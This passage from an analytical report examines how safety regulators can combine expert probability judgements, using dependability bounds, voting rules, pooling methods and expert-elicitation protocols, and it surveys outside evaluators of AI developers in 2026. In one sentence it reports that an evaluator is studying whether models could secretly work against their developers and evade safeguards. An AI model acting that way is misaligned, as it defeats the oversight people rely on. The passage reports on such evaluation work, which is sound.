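Even one assessor's probability can be consistent with a wide range of failure rates. Suppose the claim is that an emergency shutdown fails fewer than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when it has to work. The security specialist gives this claim 0.95 but hasn't said how often the shutdown would fail if the claim were false. It could be once in 9,000 demands or every time.

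Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, work out the most pessimistic view that fits such a statement. Let x be the assessor's doubt that the failure probability is below y. At worst, the failure probability is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance that the next demand fails is then at most

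(1−x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

The table applies this to the three assessors' doubts with y = 0.0001. The last column shows how the limit changes after 100 demands without a failure, using the same paper's method.

| Doubt | Highest chance of failure on the next demand | After 100 demands without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0501 | 0.0003 |
| 0.10 | 0.1001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.40 | 0.4001 | 0.0021 |

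In the middle column, doubt about the claim contributes far more to the limit than the claim itself. If the developer claimed one failure in a million, which is a hundred times stronger than the original claim, and the security specialist still had a doubt of 0.05, the limit would fall only from 0.0501 to 0.0500. To support a limit of one in 1,000, an assessor would need 99.91 per cent confidence in the original claim.

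Bishop and colleagues wrote the paper because engineers had been reasoning informally in this way. An engineer who was 99 per cent confident that a system would fail less than once in 100,000 demands would treat it as certain that the rate was no worse than one in 1,000, thinking this left a generous margin. The formula allows a failure probability of about one in 100, ten times higher than the rate the engineer assumed was safe to claim.

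They concede that the formula is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. Successful operation helps a great deal because it rules out the worst possibilities. A shutdown that always fails would fail on the first demand, and one that fails a tenth of the time is unlikely to work on 100 demands in a row. In the table, 100 successes reduce the human-factors specialist's limit from 0.40 to 0.0021, so running the tests would help far more than deciding which assessor to believe.

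These demands have to resemble real use, though, and someone has to notice every failure. For example, managers who know an emergency is only a drill may be quicker to switch off a profitable product than they would be in a real one. The limit also never falls below y, however many successes there are, unless the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults.

Another way to handle disagreement, without averaging opinions, is to check whether a weaker claim would be enough, as happened with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its protection software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and in the early 1990s industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system for which a stronger claim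 could be justified. The regulators accepted the less demanding figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

### Unanimity and majority

A panel can apply the threshold to each assessor separately and count the votes. With a threshold of 0.90, only the human-factors specialist rejects the case. Requiring unanimity is the same as applying the threshold to the lowest probability, here 0.60, so the case fails. Requiring a majority is the same as applying the threshold to the middle probability, here 0.90, so the case just passes.

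To compare the rules, suppose each of three assessors wrongly accepts an unsafe case with probability 0.2 and wrongly rejects a safe one with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, all three accept an unsafe case with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and at least one rejects a safe case with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

| Rule | Accepts an unsafe case | Rejects a safe case |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 0.2 | 0.1 |
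| Unanimity, independent errors | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Majority, independent errors | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Either rule, identical errors | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the assessors' errors are independent, a majority vote is less likely than a single assessor to accept an unsafe system or reject a safe one. Requiring unanimity to accept nearly eliminates false acceptances but rejects more than a quarter of safe systems. If the assessors always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes add nothing under either rule.

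If assessors' errors are independent and accepting an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, unanimity has a lower expected loss than a majority vote only when fewer than about 78 per cent of the cases that reach the panel are safe. If developers submit only strong cases, and 90 per cent are safe, the expected loss per case is 0.25 under unanimity and 0.12 under a majority vote. If accepting an unsafe system is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 97.5 per cent. A regulator of systems that could cause a catastrophe therefore has good reason to choose unanimity, provided that the panel is small.

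### Outliers and larger panels

One pessimist can decide the outcome under unanimity or the worst-member rule. If nine assessors say 0.95 and one says 0.60, the range is the same as for the panel of three. A rival firm could block a system by getting one sympathetic assessor appointed, but a developer who wanted an unsafe system accepted would have to win over every assessor. The lone pessimist may also be the only one who has noticed a problem, so the panel should ask for the reason behind the 0.60. The developer can then answer that reason as a defeater.

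The decision-maker might prefer to exclude unreliable opinions. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed in 1982 that people attach a reliability to each probability in the set and ignore any probability whose reliability falls below a cutoff, which they can vary with the circumstances. The decision-maker can't use this method here because nobody can supply the reliabilities.

Adding assessors can also make a decision harder. A fourth assessor who says 0.85 leaves the range unchanged, and one who says 0.50 widens it, but no new opinion can narrow it. If assessors' opinions were spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.95, a panel of three would on average cover half of that interval, and a panel of ten 82 per cent. Unanimity also becomes harder to reach. With the error rates above and independent errors, ten assessors would reject 65 per cent of safe systems.

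One remedy is to allow a single dissent. The panel of ten would then reject 26 per cent of safe systems and accept about four in every million unsafe ones, though the second figure depends heavily on the assessors' independence. The regulator should fix the size of the panel and how many dissents it permits before anyone reads the case, because otherwise an interested party could change the result by asking for another opinion.

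New evidence, unlike a new opinion, can narrow the range. If an emergency drill succeeds, and success is four times as likely when the system is safe as when it is not, the three probabilities rise to 0.987, 0.973 and 0.857, and the range narrows from 0.35 to 0.13. The failed drill in the earlier example instead widens the range from 0.35 to 0.55. This seems reasonable, since a failure can reveal disagreement that would have stayed hidden after a success.

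### When learning widens a range

A stranger problem, called dilation, is that a range can widen no matter what someone learns. A coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows this, and it also works with the safety claim. Someone who knows whether the system is safe takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "safe" or "unsafe", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They cover the markings that show which side is heads and toss the coin. Before it lands, all three assessors give heads a probability of 0.5.

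If "safe" lands face up, the coin shows heads only if the system is safe, so the range for heads becomes 0.60 to 0.95. If "unsafe" lands face up, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.40. Everyone knew in advance that they would go from an exact shared opinion to wide disagreement, yet they seem to have learned nothing from the toss about the coin or the system.

Defenders of credal sets reply that each assessor has updated correctly. The assessors disagree about safety, and the toss has connected the question of heads to that disagreement. This explains the puzzle well, but it leaves a practical difficulty. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information has a positive expected value for someone with a single probability. Dilation undermines that result for people who decide from ranges, so a cautious regulator could have a reason to avoid a test.

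A range that starts too wide causes the opposite problem. If a decision-maker expresses complete ignorance by starting with every probability from 0 to 1, she will still have that whole range after any number of inconclusive tests, because it always includes probabilities too close to 0 or 1 for those tests to change much. The panel's range avoids this because it stops short of both 0 and 1.

Ranges can also lead to poor decisions when choices come one at a time. Adam Elga gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A person who judges each bet by its worst case refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. A regulator could make the same mistake by rejecting two safeguards separately when each covers the other's weakness, so she should judge them together.

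Finally, a decision-maker who keeps the range still needs a threshold. She has to decide what probability is high enough and whether the lowest, the middle or some other figure must reach it. A pool needs a threshold too, and choosing how cautious to be is properly her job. But two regulators with the same threshold and the same reports could reach different verdicts if they apply it to different figures, and no one could tell from the reports which of them is right.

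### Asking assessors what they don't know

So far each assessor has given one number, and the range has come from the differences between them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that experts on AI catastrophe describe their own uncertainty more fully. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, with the remainder representing ignorance.

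Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one of the six sides, so the value Lohn calls the Belief is one in six. It rules out a star on two sides, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides.

These extra figures can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, sceptics put the probability of AI-induced extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and a more concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics thought there was substantial evidence against it and the concerned group thought almost nothing was known about it.

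The human-factors specialist's 0.60 is similarly ambiguous. It could mean 0.60 for the safety claim, 0.40 against and no ignorance, or 0.06 for, 0.04 against and 0.90 ignorance. Lohn uses two rules to combine these opinions with other experts'. Both multiply the experts' figures to find how far they agree and conflict. Dempster's rule then removes the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The table shows the results of combining each version of the specialist's opinion with that of a security specialist who gives 0.95 for, 0.05 against and no ignorance.

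| Human factors: for, against, ignorance | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.966 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 0.06, 0.04, 0.90 | 0.951 | 0.91 to 0.95 |

In the top row, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as multiplying the two specialists' odds, starting from an even prior. Yager's rule gives a wide range because the specialists contradict each other.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic pool instead. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce different and sometimes paradoxical results. Lohn recommends the extra questions mainly because they help people think and communicate clearly about risk, and does not claim that the answers will be more accurate.

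A safety panel could easily adopt the questions, but they would in effect let each assessor choose their own weight. In the bottom row, the human-factors specialist admits to knowing little, and the dissent almost disappears. A specialist who knew just as little but didn't admit it would keep the influence shown in the top row.

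## How independent the assessors are, and whether they should confer

Most ways of combining opinions depend on how independent the assessors are, but "independent" has three meanings in a safety review. Assessors may work apart, so that nobody hears a colleague's opinion before giving their own. They may make unrelated errors, which is what conditional independence requires. Or they may have no tie to the developer, such as payment, shares or a close friendship.

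Assessors may work separately, have no ties to the developer, or make unrelated errors, and a panel can have any one of these properties without the others. Two outside reviewers who have never met, and who take no money from the developer, may both trust the same faulty test. Two of the developer's own employees may badly want the system approved, yet use such different methods that they seldom make the same technical mistake. The pooling formulas require unrelated errors, which separate work and a lack of ties make more likely but don't guarantee. Ties can also create related errors. For example, three assessors who all hope for more work from the developer may all play down their doubts.

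### One test report, counted twice

Suppose two assessors start from even odds and do not confer. Both read the developer's report on a set of hacking exercises, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. Each also has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. One has interviewed the staff who would shut the system down, and the other has inspected the access controls. Each correctly states odds of 9 × 2 = 18, a probability of 0.947.

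There is only one test report, so the evidence supports odds of 9 × 2 × 2 = 36. A decision-maker who knows that the assessors worked apart might instead multiply their odds and get 324, which counts the report twice. The corresponding probabilities, 0.973 and 0.997, look close, but multiplying makes the doubt almost nine times too small. The error grows quickly as more assessors of the same kind join the panel.

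| Assessors | Odds each one states | Product of the odds | Odds the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 324 | 36 |
| 3 | 18 | 5,832 | 72 |
| 5 | 18 | 1,889,568 | 288 |

A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 18 in every row, which is too low.

Counting the test report once fixes the arithmetic, but it doesn't protect against a bad report. If the exercises were so poorly designed that a dangerous system would have produced the same results, their true likelihood ratio is 1. The two assessors' private evidence then supports odds of only 4, a probability of 0.80, but a decision-maker who had avoided double-counting would still assign a probability of 0.973.

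### How much experts' errors overlap

Wilson and colleagues cite empirical studies that found strong correlations between experts' judgements. They add that independence will always be a doubtful assumption under formal protocols for questioning experts, because these protocols all give every expert the same quantitative evidence beforehand. Assessors in a safety review also work from the same evidence, since they all read the same safety case.

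Software engineers have faced a similar problem when they have had several teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would seldom fail together. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, report that both theory and experiment have shown that such versions are extremely hard to make independent.

A panel would struggle to measure how correlated its assessors' errors are, because this requires questions with known answers. Suppose two assessors answer 20 such questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. If every pair on a panel of three had the same correlation, the panel could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6 independent assessors.

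The common substitute is to choose people who differ. Hanea and Nane list gender, age, experience, affiliation and world view as the usual proxies for diversity of opinion. It is sensible to vary these, but two people who differ on all five could still have relied on the same test report. A panel could learn more by asking each assessor which piece of evidence would change their opinion most if it turned out to be wrong. If two of them name the same test, someone should check it before anyone combines their judgements.

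The same problem affects panels of language models. Fifty copies of one model, like those in Barrett and colleagues' Delphi experiment, can answer separately, but they were trained on the same data and probably share its misconceptions. Using models from different companies may help, though they also learn from much of the same public text.

### Two arguments for one claim

A decision-maker can ask for a different kind of evidence instead of asking more people about the same evidence. In a two-legged argument, the developer supports one claim in two ways. A British defence standard suggested using logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. Littlewood and Wright note that the legs occasionally differ only in the people who worked on them, which makes the argument much like a panel of assessors.

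Littlewood and Wright analyse a claim that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, supported by testing and verification. In testing, engineers run the system many times and use an "oracle", a way to check whether each output is correct. In verification, they prove that the program meets its specification. The oracle may miss failures, and the specification may describe the wrong behaviour. These doubts are related because someone who misunderstands what the system should do may build the same mistake into both. Littlewood and Wright represent an expert's beliefs as a network of probabilities with 12 adjustable numbers, and work out how confident the expert should be in the claim if the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds.

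In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its original value, so a doubt of 0.10 would fall to about 0.033. Multiplying two doubts of 0.10 would give 0.01, but Littlewood and Wright warn against assuming that two legs which each justify 90 per cent confidence together justify 99 per cent.

They also found that a completely successful second leg can lower confidence. An invented example with the same structure shows how. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and the specification has a 0.9 probability of being right. A correct specification is demanding, so the proof succeeds with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A wrong specification is vague and easy to satisfy, so the proof succeeds with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. A working oracle always passes a system that meets the claim, and passes one that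 doesn't with probability 0.05. A broken oracle passes everything.

The oracle has a 0.9 chance of working. In the middle column of the table, the engineers copy it from the specification, so it works only if the specification is right. In the last column, they develop it separately, so it can fail independently of the specification.

| Successful evidence | Confidence, copied oracle | Confidence, separate oracle |
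|---|---|---|
| Proof alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tests alone | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Taken alone, the proof supports the claim, but it also raises the probability of a vague specification from 0.10 to 0.40. If the engineers copied the oracle from that specification, the proof casts doubt on the tests, which were the stronger evidence. If the oracle is separate, the tests keep their value and the proof adds further support for the claim.

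An assessor's approval could have the same effect. If the evaluation specialist approves a test plan that seems too easy to pass, the decision-maker may doubt the security specialist's opinion too, because it relied on that plan. Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often experts' beliefs about real systems would produce such reversals. But their analysis shows that a second leg needs different assumptions as well as different methods. A separate team wouldn't make the oracle safe if both teams worked from the same mistaken account of what attackers do.

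### The case for letting assessors confer

Assessors can quickly find overlapping evidence by talking to each other. If the two assessors who each stated odds of 18 discuss their evidence, they discover that both used the same test report, and each hears the other's private evidence. Both can then state the correct odds of 36 without a meta-expert telling them what evidence they shared.

Once the assessors have exchanged all their evidence, the decision-maker must switch from multiplying their figures to averaging them, because each figure already includes what the other assessors know. If she multiplies the new odds, she gets 1,296, which is further from the truth than the 324 she would have got before they spoke. She therefore needs to know whether the assessors have conferred, even if she knows nothing else about them.

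Assessors can also explain their own fields to each other. After hearing why executives might delay a shutdown, the security specialist may realise that they assumed a prompt shutdown when they gave 0.95. The security specialist could also correct the others by telling them about an automatic cut-off that works without the executives, if there is one. A pooling formula can't recover either fact from the three probabilities alone.

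### The case for keeping them apart

People tend to stay close to the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the human-factors specialist hears the security specialist's 0.95 before answering and, without learning anything else, moves halfway towards it in log-odds, from 0.60 to 0.84. The logarithmic pool for the three assessors then rises from 0.864 to 0.907, so the case now passes the 0.90 threshold.

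Status can do similar damage. Hanea and Nane warn of groupthink and halo effects, in which a good general impression of someone makes their particular opinions seem better. They also report research in which experts' status was unrelated to their ability to give unbiased, accurate judgements. If that is true of a review panel, members who defer to the most senior person discard their own information in favour of a judgement that is no more likely to be accurate.

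Discussion can also hide a disagreement that the decision-maker needs to see. If the human-factors specialist gives way, the record will show three people at about 0.90, but not that one of them doubted the shutdown. Hanea and Nane note that some groups can't reach consensus even after a facilitated discussion, and that imposing it may mask the members' differences of opinion.

People who prefer to combine judgements by formula often discourage long discussions because they might make the judgements dependent. Hanea and Nane say that very few studies have tested this effect, and that even fewer found it harmful. This gives some support to letting assessors talk, but so few studies can't show that talking is safe on a panel where careers or licences are at stake.

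### Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield

Several protocols try to get the benefits of discussion while limiting the harm. They begin in much the same way, with the organisers choosing the experts, training them to express uncertainty as probabilities and giving them a shared dossier of evidence. The organisers write a full account of the process afterwards.

In the probabilistic Delphi method, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, the assessors usually work online and in their own time. Each gives a probability and written reasons for it. If the question concerns a quantity, they instead give three quantiles and the lowest and highest plausible values. The organiser then sends everyone all the figures and reasons, without names, and the assessors answer again, with reasons. There are normally two or three rounds, and the process stops after a fixed number or when nobody changes their answer. The organiser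 then averages the final figures with equal weights.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful assessor to dominate. It offers less protection on a panel of three specialists, because a paragraph about a hacking exercise more or less identifies its author. The assessors also can't question one another directly, which is a drawback when the reasons come from fields they don't know.

The IDEA protocol takes its name from its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each assessor first studies the question and answers alone. The organiser shows the group its answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion in which the assessors explain their reasoning, data and assumptions without being pushed towards consensus. Each assessor may then revise their answer privately, and the organiser combines the second answers in a linear pool, with weights that are equal or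 based on test questions. The human-factors specialist can therefore explain the shutdown problem to everyone, hear their replies and still report 0.60.

The Sheffield method aims for an agreed answer. The assessors attend a workshop, in person or online, and record their own judgements before they talk. A facilitator then leads them in discussing their differences and asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. The group's answer is that observer's opinion, so nobody has to adopt it personally. The human-factors specialist might accept that the observer would say 0.80 while still believing 0.60.

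Imagining the observer makes it easier for assessors to agree without pretending to be convinced. However, a rational observer would want to know how reliable each assessor is and which of them share evidence, so the group has in effect imagined a meta-expert and must guess what this person knows. Wilson and colleagues also warn that a few vocal members may dominate a Sheffield workshop, that others may defer to rank, and that assessing several quantities typically takes days.

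Wilson and colleagues report favourable results for their own version of Delphi, but these don't show which protocol is best. They tested the final Bayesian step on the Delft studies, which used the Classical Model, where experts usually answer without extensive discussion. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether exchanging reasons over several rounds improves the answers. A fair trial would give similar panels the same claims under each protocol and wait to see which claims proved true, but this is seldom possible with safety claims.

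### Does discussion create a meta-expert?

Discussion can supply part of what a meta-expert would know. By the end, the assessors may have a good list of who relied on which test and which assumptions they share, and an outsider can check that list against the documents. They learn much less about each other's calibration. When one assessor explains network security clearly and confidently, the others may catch a contradiction or an unanswered question, but they still can't tell whether the speaker's probability of 0.95 should have been 0.80.

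Agreement after assessors confer is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can reach it by learning something or by giving way. The decision-maker can try to tell which happened by comparing each assessor's figures from before and after. If the human-factors specialist's probability that the system is safe rises from 0.60 to 0.88, their odds have risen from 1.5 to 7.3. They should then be able to name something they learned that is about five times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't, which might be a record of the automatic cut-off working in realistic tests.

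The specialist might answer that the other two seemed very sure. That can be a good reason to change one's own mind, since a colleague's opinion is evidence. But the pool already includes those colleagues' opinions, so a specialist who revises a judgement for this reason makes the panel count those opinions twice.

The comparison works only if the panel keeps the first figures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something similar with its written review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that automate research and development. It later updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the argument, and published both versions with an appendix on how they differed.

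### Outside reviewers of AI developers in late 2026

Few reviewers have no tie to the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a field of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Demand for reviewers grew suddenly in September 2026, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that no law required this, although the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers.

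Money can tie an assessor to the company it assesses. In September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

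METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. But companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products, which METR has said gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. It has also disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected how METR ran the project. For example, METR let companies leave silently and was fairly selective about which of their redactions it challenged.

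Reviewers also depend on the developer for access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff are allowed to talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about topics such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

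OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI says that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

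Critics think the terms fall well short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees at all, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo says its assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

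Employees may be cautious even where the rules let them talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Assessors also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

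The right to publish varies even within one company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator at Anthropic. Organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR, the only one at the top level, can also publish without permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. At OpenAI, Goodfire's main audience is the company's own researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish its findings.

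Publication doesn't oblige a company to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the share of findings they ignored could be lower.

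A decision-maker couldn't simply pool the opinions of OpenAI's four assessors, even if each gave a probability, because their conclusions would support different claims in a safety case. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. The four may still share errors, because they all depend on OpenAI for much of their evidence. If the company's monitoring system failed to record an incident, several of them could miss it, even if they worked separately and were free to publish.

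## Whether assessors of safety claims can be scored

The Classical Model scores assessors on seed questions, mostly about quantities. But a safety panel wants to know who is good at judging whether a system is safe enough, and it's much harder to collect a track record for that kind of judgement.

### When experts know more

Rae and Alexander reviewed research on expert judgements of major accident risk. They consider three reasons an expert might forecast better than a layperson: having information that others lack, understanding what causes accidents, and being good at forecasting in general.

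Extra information helps little when there have been few accidents to learn from. In one study that Rae and Alexander describe, insurance underwriters, who regularly saw mortality data at work, judged mortality risks only slightly better than laypeople. When nobody knows the answer until after the experts have given their estimates, experts are no more accurate than laypeople but state narrower ranges.

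Years of practice don't help much either unless people find out when they were wrong. Rae and Alexander cite an argument that the failure rates required of safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the lowest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for such systems. An engineer could therefore assess these systems for an entire career without learning whether any of the estimates were right. Rae and Alexander think an expert who gives a probability in these circumstances is really endorsing the design and the process that produced it. On that view, the security specialist's 0.95 mainly means that the developer seems to have done careful work.

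They are more hopeful about experts who understand the causes involved. Engineers can predict how a fire will spread or how a structure will behave under a load, because a few well-understood principles cover most of what matters. Scientists can estimate how carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature much better than anyone can predict how governments will respond. In the cyber case, a security specialist may be able to judge reliably whether an access control blocks a known attack. Predicting whether executives will switch off a profitable product is more like predicting what governments will do.

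General forecasting skill may also exist, but Rae and Alexander say that people who have it can be identified only by their past performance, and that disasters are too rare to provide enough of a track record.

Strigini accepts that safety cases can't avoid expert judgement, but observes people usually use it for the hardest issues. He thinks a safety case should argue those issues openly, so that others can check the reasoning, and rely on unaided judgement only for simpler points. He also warns that decision-makers can end up more confident in a prediction than the experts who made it.

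He cites a finding that people seem to judge probabilities better when they count events than when they reason about probability in the abstract. A panel could therefore ask the human-factors specialist how many of the next 20 emergency drills will end in a prompt shutdown. The panel could then check the answer against the results of the drills.

### Fifty-nine claims

Suppose an assessor says she is 99 per cent sure of every claim she endorses, but only 95 per cent of them are true. Her doubt is five times too small. For n claims with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one proves false is

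1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose an assessor states 99 per cent confidence in each of a series of independent claims but is right only 95 per cent of the time. She would have to assess 59 claims before the chance of at least one being false reached 95 per cent. Even then, one false claim wouldn't show that she is overconfident, because an assessor who is right 99 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of at least one false claim in 59.

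| False claims among 59 | Chance if right 99% of the time | Chance if right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 57% |

Exactly one failure is about twice as likely for the well-calibrated assessor as for the overconfident one, so it is weak evidence of good calibration. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the overconfident assessor and at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing the well-calibrated one, the panel needs 181 resolved claims and should treat five or more failures as a sign of overconfidence.

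Few people have answered that many questions. Hanea and Nane tested their calibration score on geopolitical forecasts collected over four years from 150 participants. Only 39 participants answered at least 25 questions, and nobody answered more than 96.

Even a contest involving professional forecasters can end without a clear winner. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings, and their team scored slightly higher. But if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93 per cent of the time.

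A decision-maker can change an assessor's weight before she has proof. If an assessor endorses 59 claims and all are true, the odds that the assessor is the well-calibrated kind rise about elevenfold. Claims given less extreme probabilities also provide information faster. With roughly the same error rates as before, about 60 claims are enough to tell whether an assessor who says 80 per cent is right 80 or 60 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to ask about things the assessors are unsure of, but this won't show how well they judge claims they consider nearly certain, which safety decisions often depend on.

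Correlated outcomes increase the number of claims needed. If a panel checks ten claims from each safety case, and outcomes within a case have a correlation of 0.2, the ten claims count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6 independent ones. A panel that reviewed six cases a year would need more than eight years to collect the equivalent of 181 independent claims, and by then it would be reviewing very different AI systems.

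### Systems that never enter use

A panel learns most about the systems it accepts. Suppose two assessors each review 100 systems, of which 80 are safe, and a regulator always follows their advice. One approves 78 safe systems and two unsafe ones. The other approves 39 safe systems and one unsafe one. Even if the regulator eventually learns the truth about every approved system, it will see the same error rate for both assessors, one wrong approval in 40. The stricter assessor has also rejected 41 safe systems, but nobody finds out because those systems never enter use.

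The outcomes of accepted systems can also mislead. Five years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety claim was true, because a much riskier system would probably also have run that long without one. If analysts recorded the claim as true anyway, an assessor who approved every system would have an almost perfect record.

The regulator could reduce this bias by paying for further tests of some rejected systems in a contained environment. These tests would show whether a particular objection was right, for example whether an attacker could get past the access controls. They wouldn't measure how often a system in public use would cause a catastrophe.

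### From seed questions to safety claims

The alternative is to score assessors on questions that do resolve, called seed questions, and assume that the skill transfers. Rae and Alexander describe a dispute over this assumption between Cooke and the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions largely measure how well people express uncertainty as probabilities. Someone who knows little about the subject but is well calibrated may therefore outscore an expert who is more accurate but overconfident. They see no reason to think the better-calibrated person will also do better on the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration won't carry over to the real question.

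Each argument puts the burden of proof on the other side, so evidence would help. The Delft studies give Cooke some support, because performance weights also did better on seed questions that analysts had held out. But those questions came from the same studies as the others and concerned the same kind of quantity.

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that some people have lasting skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Rae and Alexander accept that the skill may be general, but point out that the questions were mostly about politics and current affairs, so the superforecasters may instead have known more about those subjects.

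Good calibration on most subjects can also hide bias on a few. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which are the areas a safety panel would worry about most.

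The form of the question may matter too. Safety claims are often conditional, since they concern what would happen if a developer released a system with certain safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The AI forecasters seemed not to fully understand the concept, so human experts may not have the same problem. A panel that uses AI assessors should check whether they do.

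### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

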